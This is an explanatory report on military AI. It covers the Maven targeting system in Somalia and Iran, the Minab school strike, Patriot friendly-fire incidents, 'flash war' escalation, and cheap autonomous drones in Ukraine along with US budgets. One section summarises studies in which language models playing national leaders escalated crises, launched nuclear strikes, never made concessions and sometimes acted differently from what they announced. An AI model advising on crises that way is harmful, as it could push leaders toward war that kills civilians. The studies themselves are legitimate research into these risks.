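Supporters of Maven argue that better detection should reduce civilian deaths. Somalia is the earliest place to check this. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept, found no evidence that Maven reduced harm there and reports that civilian deaths rose after Maven was introduced.

That timing does not show that Maven caused the rise. President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in March 2017, months before the software arrived, and the number of strikes increased. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians with or without the software. The analysis does weaken the claim that the software made these strikes safer, because any benefit was too small to show up in the civilian toll.

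### Venezuela and Iran

Much less is public about the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early 2026. Kraus writes that Maven reportedly supported it, and according to other reports, the military used Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti (2026), in the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites Maduro as an example of the moving targets that AI helps the military identify. The Pentagon has not explained what the software did, and there seems to be no public evidence linking it to any deaths in the raid.

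US forces used Maven in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its role at a Palantir conference on 12 March. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, he said that Maven combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to hit each target and generated plans of attack, including which munitions to use. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026), citing Reuters, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

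It is unclear how many of those targets the software found. According to Military Times, Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson, however, says that language models sped up the steps that lead to a decision and did not find targets. Her account fits better with Albergotti's, in which the military had built up its list of fixed sites in Iran over decades. In a strike that Maven "supported", people may therefore have chosen the target years earlier, and software may only have helped to schedule the attack.

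The claims about speed are just as hard to check. Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells the system, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in Iran one person planned about 2,000 in two weeks. That would cut the labor per target more than a thousandfold, whereas Probasco reported a hundredfold reduction in staff from the exercises.

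### The school in Minab

Most of the argument about AI in the Iran war concerns a missile strike on the war's first morning that hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children, while UN and Iranian officials report at least 168. An unnamed official told Michigan Public (2026) that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

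The building had once been part of the base, but satellite images show a wall between them by 2016. According to The Decoder, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, an American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends largely on manual entry. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its record, and it remained listed as a military site.

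In March, former officials told Semafor that people were to blame, not AI. They argued that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since comparing old and new satellite images, or just searching the internet, could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but somebody would have had to ask for the comparison, and it is not known whether anyone did. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought the missile had gone to the coordinates it was given.

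Later reporting put more of the blame on AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who listed flawed intelligence, outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes this reporting, but its headline overstates it. The Pentagon has not published the review, and AI was only one of the causes listed.

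The two accounts are compatible. An old human error was already in the database, and no detector seems to have mistaken a school for a naval base, so Maven's accuracy figures have little bearing on this case. AI could have contributed to the deaths without misidentifying anything if planners relied on software to move through the list faster, with fewer people to question each entry. That they did so is still an allegation.

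### Who has to check a target

US targeting doctrine leaves the decision to strike with a commander. It also describes target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder notes that vetting is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It remains unclear whether Central Command, which ran the war, used vetting for Minab, though the command did review its targets before the war.

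Making vetting compulsory would directly address the failure at Minab, although a quick check against the same outdated database would have found nothing wrong. Some targeting experts instead want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Most mismatches would probably be harmless, so this use of image recognition has a base-rate problem too, but its false alarms would take up analysts' time rather than kill families.

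Hudson criticizes a different gap, the lack of any rule requiring the military to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly after a strike that kills many civilians. The handling of the Minab strike supports his criticism. More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings, according to Associated Press (2026). Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent.

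## The danger of machines starting or widening a war, 2003 to 2026

Staff preparing strikes on fixed sites can have months to notice a mistake, but a crew defending a base against ballistic missiles may have seconds. The US Army therefore automated air defense long before it had AI that could recognize a tank. Its Patriot batteries, which protect troops and cities against missiles and aircraft, fire only with an operator's authorization in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode they fire unless an operator stops them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

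### How Patriots shot down allied aircraft

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. That classification allowed the battery to fire in self-defense. Britain's defence ministry blamed a failure of the aircraft's friend-or-foe system, which sends a coded reply to a radio challenge. According to The Register (2004), the ministry also described the American crew as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology and short of equipment that could have identified the Tornado.

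Commanders then tried a compromise. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that they left the batteries in automatic mode but switched the launchers to standby, so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. In April, interference made a radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no ballistic missile, and hit a nearby Navy F-18, although nobody involved had decided to shoot at an aircraft.

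Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where misidentification was much less likely. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, but it used much the same logic and gave operators few ways to influence an attack once it had begun.

Poor training made this worse. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track the whole sky. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army also cut training and put less experienced crews in charge. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on the automatic mode.

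Events moved too fast for the crews to make up for these weaknesses. An Army general later asked how to keep people alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks people do this very badly, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army taught them. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the Texas National Security Review, examines earlier causes in how the military buys weapons and develops their software.

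The number of friendly aircraft also made mistakes likely. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days. With about 60 Patriot batteries watching the sky, there were millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. The Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and stopped eight, and probably the ninth, but two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley mostly agrees, but he notes that a large salvo of missiles would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot.

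In a third incident, a Patriot mistakenly tracked an American fighter, whose pilot thought the battery was an enemy's and attacked its radar. An automated action had provoked an attack, and the exchange went no further because both sides were American. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force took away the Patriots' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, but two hostile countries would have no shared commander to impose such a limit.

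### From flash crash to flash war

The fear that automated forces could provoke each other in this way is often called "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to a joint report that year by two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a trader set a program to sell about $4.1 billion in stock index futures. The program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth with each other, which raised the volume and made the selling program sell faster.

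The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Every trading program had followed its owner's instructions. Futures prices stopped falling after the futures exchange automatically halted trading for five seconds, and the stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

Scharre applied the lesson to weapons in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Rival militaries keep their software secret, so nobody can test in advance how their systems will interact. The systems could respond to each other faster than any commander could follow. Nobody can pause a war for five seconds, as an exchange can pause trading, or cancel a missile strike afterwards.

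Suppose two countries, North and South, patrol a disputed strait with armed drones. South also has a patrol boat there with 30 sailors. Each side has set its drones to act without waiting for approval, because the other side jams radio links. One morning, a northern drone's navigation fails.

| Time | What happens | The rule behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The faulty drone drifts toward the southern boat | None, it is a malfunction |
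| 5 seconds | Southern drones jam it | Jam anything that comes within three kilometers |
| 10 seconds | Five northern drones close in around it | Protect a drone that loses contact |
| 15 seconds | Southern drones shoot down two of the six | Treat a group approaching the boat as an attack |
| 20 seconds | The other northern drones fire back and pass the boat's position to a missile battery on shore | Return fire and report the source |
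| 60 seconds | A northern missile, fired in automatic mode, hits the boat | Destroy ships that support an attack |
| 2 minutes | Duty officers on both sides receive their first reports | |

Each rule looks defensive and neither government chose to attack, but the machines have still started a battle. South has lost sailors, and North has a record showing that South fired first. Leaders on both sides must now decide whether to go to war while knowing very little about what went wrong.

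Whether an exchange like this grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. If North fires *a* shots for every shot it receives, and South fires *b*, each full round multiplies the number of shots by *a* × *b*. If both numbers are 1.5, one stray shot becomes about 58 by the fifth round, but if both are 0.8, the exchange dies out. The formula leaves out the fact that real forces run out of ammunition and targets. Rules that made each side fire back less than it receives would calm an accident, but a commander who expects a real attack has good reason to fire back more.

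No flash war is known to have happened. Most weapons that fire without approval, such as the Phalanx, shoot down incoming missiles and drones, which kills nobody and gives the other side little to retaliate against. The risk becomes serious when autonomous weapons are also allowed to attack the launchers, ships and bases that an attack came from.

In 2020 RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues on a wargame. People played the governments in an imagined future crisis in East Asia in which both sides made wide use of autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also warned that machines may be worse than people at reading signals of restraint. The wargame was a small exercise among experts, so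 it shows how such a crisis could go wrong but not how likely that is.

### Language models as crisis leaders

Researchers have since given the leaders' roles to language models. No one in this field proposes letting a model start a war, but Maven now includes language models and militaries are trying them out for planning, so their advice could influence the people who make that decision.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented countries interacting over 14 turns, each representing a day. In each run, one language model played all eight countries, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack). They scored every action from −2 for de-escalation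 to 60 for nuclear use.

All five models escalated early on, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over a whole run. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. Every model built up its military, even though disarming brought benefits such as political stability.

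Nuclear attacks made up at most 0.21% of the actions of the four models that had been trained to be safe and follow instructions. Each run contained hundreds of actions, so at that rate GPT-3.5 launched an average of 1.2 nuclear attacks per run in the neutral scenario, though a few runs may account for most of them. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the safety training, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

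*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with human players, which Rivera's simulation had not done. In the study, 214 national security experts worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China, in a game that offered no nuclear options. The researchers then had language models simulate the teams. Overall, the models agreed considerably with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices, which is good evidence that the models were not imitating how real people differ.

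*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own.

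At least one side launched limited, or tactical, nuclear strikes in 95% of the games. When a model threatened or used nuclear weapons, its opponent backed down only a quarter of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and rarely used nuclear weapons in those games, but with a deadline it always used them and won three-quarters of the time.

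All-out nuclear war happened three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that Payne had added to imitate accidents. The rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming more extreme than the player intended, and only the player who had the accident knew that it was one. In both cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something short of all-out war, and the rule escalated it. If the chance of an accident is 10% each time, the chance of at least one in seven such actions is about even, so leaders who expect to control each step of an escalation are taking a growing risk.

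The latest large test, published in August 2026, found much less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed countries and picked one of five options. Each model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of its answers, and almost all of these were threats. Models picked nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States.

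| | Format | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries, 14 turns | 0 to 0.21% of actions by the safety-trained models, about 7% by the untrained one |
| Payne | Two countries, up to 40 turns | Tactical weapons in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One question, five options | Under 2% of answers |

### What the simulations can show

These figures measure different things, because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon and a single question gives it only one. The rules of Payne's games also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game. The instructions also told some players that their opportunity might not come again. Models that escalated may simply have been responding to these rules and instructions.

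The rules did not force them to, however. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling, such as putting forces on alert. Other pairs of models launched nuclear strikes in the same set-up. A military command could therefore get very different advice depending on which model it adopts, and it could not assume that a model that is cautious in one test will stay cautious under a deadline.

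None of the experiments can show how likely a real command is to escalate. Real leaders have advisers, allies, doubts about their information and a fear of dying. A deployed model would have its own instructions and documents, and could behave differently from the tested version. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and acknowledge that different prompts or training could have made their models more or less aggressive. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios because the two varied together.

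Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their answers to the same question, a result that depends much less on realism. They asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of those prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. The study did not test people for comparison, and experts disagree with each other too, but an officer can at least ask a human adviser to explain a change of mind.

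### Reasons for restraint

Whether drones make a crisis calmer depends on the rules their owners set. Defenders of drones apply Arkin's argument about soldiers to whole countries, and correctly say that machines could calm a crisis because they can risk waiting before they fire. The drones in the strait could have held their fire, but South had sailors to protect. Owners may also refuse to let an enemy destroy an expensive force one drone at a time.

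The record of lost drones gives the argument better support. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes in response, then called them off, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and brought it down. The United States protested and kept flying. By contrast, when a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor in December 2019, the United States bombed the militia it blamed. Days later, after a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

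The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran wargames in which an enemy shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. He reports in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone.

That is a strong reply to the fear that every clash between drones will lead to war, but a weaker one to the fear of flash war. Trump had hours to reconsider in 2019, and nobody had died, whereas the exchange in the strait reached a crewed boat within a minute. Restraint over lost drones may also encourage governments to shoot them down more often and send them into more dangerous places, which would create more incidents that could go wrong. The calming effect probably lasts as long as machines fight only machines and people decide what happens next.

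### AI and nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, or less if launched from a nearby submarine, so a president might have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. AI could help by sorting sensor data, checking for errors and preparing options faster. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which controls the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve the command's decisions but must never make them.

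The best-known false alarm shows why people want a human in that position. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. A person can also get this wrong, and a better computer might not have raised the alarm. But Petrov used knowledge of how wars start that the system lacked, and he was willing to doubt it, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had learned to trust theirs.

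Some governments may still see an advantage in automation. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less control over carrying it out. A country that fears an attack could kill its leaders has the most reason to want such a system. The Soviet Union built one, known in the West as Dead Hand, that could help order a launch if its commanders were dead, though it kept some people in the process.

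Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment first and urged Russia and China to match it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

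The statement is valuable because it came from two rivals who agreed on very little else about military AI. It is also easy to keep, since it is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not define human control. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the software that detects a launch, estimates what the enemy intends, or drafts the options for responding. A president who ordered a nuclear strike because of a false warning from an AI system would not have violated it.

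## The move to cheap drones in large numbers, 2022 to 2026

The United States owns only a few hundred Reapers because each costs tens of millions of dollars. The war in Ukraine made much cheaper drones more important. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, the two armies fought mainly with tanks, artillery and missiles. Within about three years, small drones were causing most of the casualties. A typical one is a racing quadcopter that costs a few hundred dollars and carries an explosive charge into a vehicle or trench several miles from its pilot.

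Roman Kostenko, a senior member of the Ukrainian parliament's defense committee, told The New York Times in early 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides, though this was an official's estimate rather than an independent count. Around the same time, the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine had turned to drones partly because it was short of artillery shells, which cost more and often miss, while small domestic workshops could build drones.

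### How jamming pushes toward autonomy

Soldiers protect themselves from these drones largely by jamming the radio link, which means broadcasting noise on the frequencies it uses. In 2023 RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming.

A jammer on a vehicle is most effective just before a drone hits the vehicle. In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the jammer's noise gets stronger as the drone approaches, while the pilot's signal, which comes from miles behind, gets weaker. The pilot therefore tends to lose control in the last stretch of the flight.

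To counter jamming, engineers can switch to frequencies that the enemy isn't jamming yet. They can also control the drone through a glass fiber that unrolls behind it, as the winner of the first Gauntlet did, or add terminal guidance. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works, and the software then looks for the marked shape in each new video frame and steers toward it. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, reported in 2025 that this kind of software raised the hit rate of Ukrainian attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. In those attacks, a pilot had already found the target. The Ukrainian manufacturer who said that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets was talking about the harder job of finding them.

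With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target, so the Pentagon would call the weapon semi-autonomous. But the defender can buy a stronger jammer. Suppose a truck's jammer cuts off drones at 400 meters. Jamming range grows roughly with the square root of power, so a jammer 25 times as powerful would cut them off at about 2 kilometers. At 100 kilometers an hour, the software would then have to fly the drone alone for 72 seconds instead of 14. The pilot can probably make out the truck and mark it at 400 meters, but at 2 kilometers a cheap camera shows a speck at best. The attacker can then give up on the truck or let the software look for it, so better electronic defenses push attackers toward weapons that select their own targets.

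Jamming of satellite navigation adds to the pressure to automate drones. Ukraine has disrupted GPS-guided weapons so effectively that Russia's V2U drone instead navigates by comparing live camera images with stored photos of the terrain, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. A drone that already carries a camera and a computer for navigation needs only more software to look for targets. Armies are also short of skilled pilots, and a pilot can fly only one of these drones at a time.

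People can still choose a drone's targets when the enemy jams radio signals. A fiber-optic cable keeps the operator connected to the drone out to about 20 kilometers, and a drone can attack a bridge or a fuel depot at coordinates that a person entered before launch. Software that selects targets is mainly useful against things that move or hide beyond the reach of any link. Those are often the most important targets in a long war, which is why both Russia and Ukraine are experimenting with such software.

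### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The gas station strike of 6 July 2026 is the best-documented case of a drone killing people after apparently choosing its own target. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that the drone's software had picked the exact target. Meduza, an independent Russian news site, lists their evidence in *NYT* (2026), its summary of the New York Times investigation. Most of that evidence would also fit a simpler drone that flew a stored route to a stored location.

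| What investigators found | Would it fit a drone that only follows a stored route? |
|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator | Yes |
| None of the group of about six was transmitting | Yes |
| They carried cameras and stored images of the terrain | Yes, for navigation |
| They carried a small Nvidia computer | Yes, for navigation |
| The code listed kinds of objects to recognize and attack | No |

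The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's article *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the same point about the missing antennas. The case therefore depends on the code. The Russians had not encrypted the computer, so Ukrainian experts could read its contents. They say the software had been trained to recognize objects including propane tanks. Outsiders have to trust their reading, and Ukraine is a party to the war. The Times's reporters saw the computers inside two similar drones that had failed to explode, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

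It is also unclear what that drone was aiming at when it struck, because it hit the wall of a building next to the gas station. Bondar told the Times that if the findings hold up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. She has written that Russian systems are not fully autonomous at every stage of a mission, according to Newsbeast, a Greek news site. That fits this case, since people chose the city and the gas station.

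If the investigators are right, better image recognition would not have saved the victims, because someone had decided to train the software on propane tanks and send it into a city. Even a perfect detector would have attacked a tank with people standing nearby. Colonel Serhiy Minaev, who commands air defense in Zaporizhzhia, said the world would be living in the film *Terminator* within a few years. The parts are easy to get. Nvidia sells the computer to students and startups for a few hundred dollars, and middlemen sell it to Russia, though Nvidia does not.

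Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defense minister, said that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests.

### The earlier claim about Libya

In 2021, news reports announced the first killing by an autonomous weapon. That March, a UN panel monitoring the arms embargo on Libya had described fighting near Tripoli the year before, in which Turkish-backed forces chased the retreating troops of the warlord Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down" the convoys, and named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes on its target. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find".

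The panel described what the weapon had been programmed to do. It did not identify an attack in which the software chose the target, or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not attack a person unless an operator pressed the button. The panel had wreckage but published no code, so it could not show which mode the drone had been flying in.

The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much stronger than the evidence from Libya, because it includes a date, a place, the names of the dead and software that somebody has read. But neither case proves that a machine chose to kill a person. In Libya nobody has shown that the machine made the choice, and in Zaporizhzhia the software was apparently looking for tanks of gas.

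### Replicator

The Pentagon's first large response to the war in Ukraine was Replicator, a plan to counter China by fielding "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it in August 2023. China has more ships, missiles and troops near Taiwan than the United States can easily send there, and Hicks wanted to make up for that with machines the military could accept losing. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion for the plan over two years. Its early choices included the semi-autonomous Switchblade 600.

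By the August 2025 deadline, the military had received hundreds of drones, not thousands, according to press reports. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of the chosen systems were unreliable and others were too expensive or too slow to build in the planned numbers. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could control many drones from different companies. Reuters described a Navy test off California in the summer of 2025 in which one drone boat stalled and another ran into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water.

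Replicator still helped by pushing companies to build for quantity and showing the Pentagon where its buying process was slow. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) inherited its work, and MeriTalk's *Hegseth Signals New Autonomous Warfare Sub-Unified Command* calls the group "essentially" a successor.

### LUCAS and the Gulf task forces

The first cheap long-range drone that the US military used in combat was LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System, a copy of Iran's Shahed-136. The Arizona company SpektreWorks had first built a version as a target for training air defense crews. According to Military Times' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026), that target version flies about 500 miles and carries up to 40 pounds, and each LUCAS costs around $35,000.

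On 3 December 2025, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron for LUCAS drones called Task Force Scorpion Strike (date from Airforce Technology, *US CENTCOM confirms first combat use of LUCAS drones*, 2026). Later that month, a crew launched one of the drones from a Navy ship. The squadron fired LUCAS drones at Iran on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The military has said little about what they hit. Samuel Bendett, who studies military drones at the Center for a New American Security, said on the day of the attack that it was unclear how they had been used (Slayton, *Iran strike marks first time US used new one-way attack drones*, 2026).

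In July, Central Command said it had attacked Iran with one-way drones in the air and at sea. *The American Shahed* (Prentis, 2026) called this a first, but that can only be true of the sea drones. Central Command has since formed a second unit, Task Force Falcon Strike, in which American forces and Middle Eastern partners will use one-way attack drones in the air, on the water and under it. Bahrain joined on 30 September, according to Voice of America. The Army wants LUCAS too, for long-range attacks on targets such as warships (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *The Army's Plan For Employing LUCAS Kamikaze Drones Against Its Adversaries*).

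LUCAS is cheap but not especially intelligent. When it flies to coordinates a person has entered, it does not select its own target, so by the Pentagon's definitions it is no more autonomous than a cruise missile, although press reports call it autonomous. Bendett notes that it can also loiter and wait for the right moment. The Pentagon has not explained who or what would choose the moment and the target.

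A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million, according to the Czech newspaper article *Američané okopírovali íránské šáhedy, teď s nimi vybombili ajatolláhy* (Lidovky.cz). The same money buys 57 LUCAS drones, which together carry about 2,280 pounds of warhead, a little over twice the Tomahawk's load of about 1,000 pounds. The drones are better against many soft targets, such as radars and parked aircraft, but much worse against a bunker.

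### What it costs to stop a cheap drone

The stronger economic argument for cheap drones is that shooting one down can cost far more than the drone itself. In its fiscal year 2025 budget request, the Army asked for 230 of the newest Patriot interceptor missiles for about $963 million, or roughly $4.2 million each. A defender who fires one at a $35,000 drone spends about 120 times as much as the attacker, even if the missile hits.

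That comparison leaves out the value of what the missile protects. If the drone has an even chance of destroying a $10 million radar, letting it through costs the defender $5 million on average, so the missile is worth firing. The bigger problem is the limited supply of missiles. An attacker could use up that year's entire order by sending 230 drones, which would cost about $8 million in total. The radars and aircraft would then be exposed to ballistic missiles, which Patriot can stop but cheaper defenses generally can't. Mark Esper, a former defense secretary, warned after the first strikes on Iran that the United States lacked the industrial base to replace such interceptors quickly.

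Defenders can stop slow drones without using Patriot missiles. Ukraine also uses guns, jamming and interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and it takes three to bring down one attacking drone, the defender spends $9,000, about a quarter of what the attacker spent. Cheap drones therefore favor the attacker only until the defender has cheap defenses in large numbers. Those defenses lead to more autonomy, because a crew facing hundreds of drones at once can't manually steer an interceptor toward each one.

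### The $54 billion request

Reports of the Pentagon's drone budget for fiscal year 2027 contain several totals that seem to conflict.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $50 billion | Defense Secretary Hegseth's October figure for autonomous and robotic systems |
| $53.6 billion | The budget request's "Drone Dominance" heading |
| Over $54 billion | DAWG, the autonomous warfare group |
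| About $74 billion | Every drone and counter-drone item in the request |

Hegseth's $50 billion is probably mostly the same money as the $53.6 billion, although Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) describes the two as separate and the budget request does not make clear whether they are. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that his $50 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants from Congress on top of the ordinary defense budget. Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026) reports that nearly all of DAWG's new money depends on the same package. If the two sums were separate, they would total more than $100 billion, well above the $74 billion total for everything related to drones.

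The $53.6 billion request covers much more than attack drones: $16.9 billion for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying troops under attack, $4.5 billion for software and systems that let drones work together, and $4.3 billion for personnel and institutions. The $1.1 billion program of drone contests shares the name "Drone Dominance" but is far smaller. If the Pentagon spent the whole $16.9 billion on drones, it could buy about 3.4 million at the first Gauntlet's price of $5,000 each, or about 480,000 at the price of a LUCAS. Hegseth's promise of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack drones, and later millions, is therefore plausible on price if Congress approves the money.

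By December 2026 that looked unlikely. The administration had chosen reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The House had proposed $60 billion for defense instead of $350 billion. In November Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full package "is not going to happen", Defense Daily reported in *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. He thought a version with about $100 billion for defense was more likely to pass. Republicans on the Senate's spending committee moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular defense bill, according to Defense Daily.

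In early December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not provide the money, though he still expected to find it in other ways. He said reconciliation had been an option for the two years when Republicans could pass such a bill with their own votes, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said the Pentagon might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

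### AutoWarCom and Project Agincourt

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, in September 2026. He said that no single type of drone wins wars and that the lesson from Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

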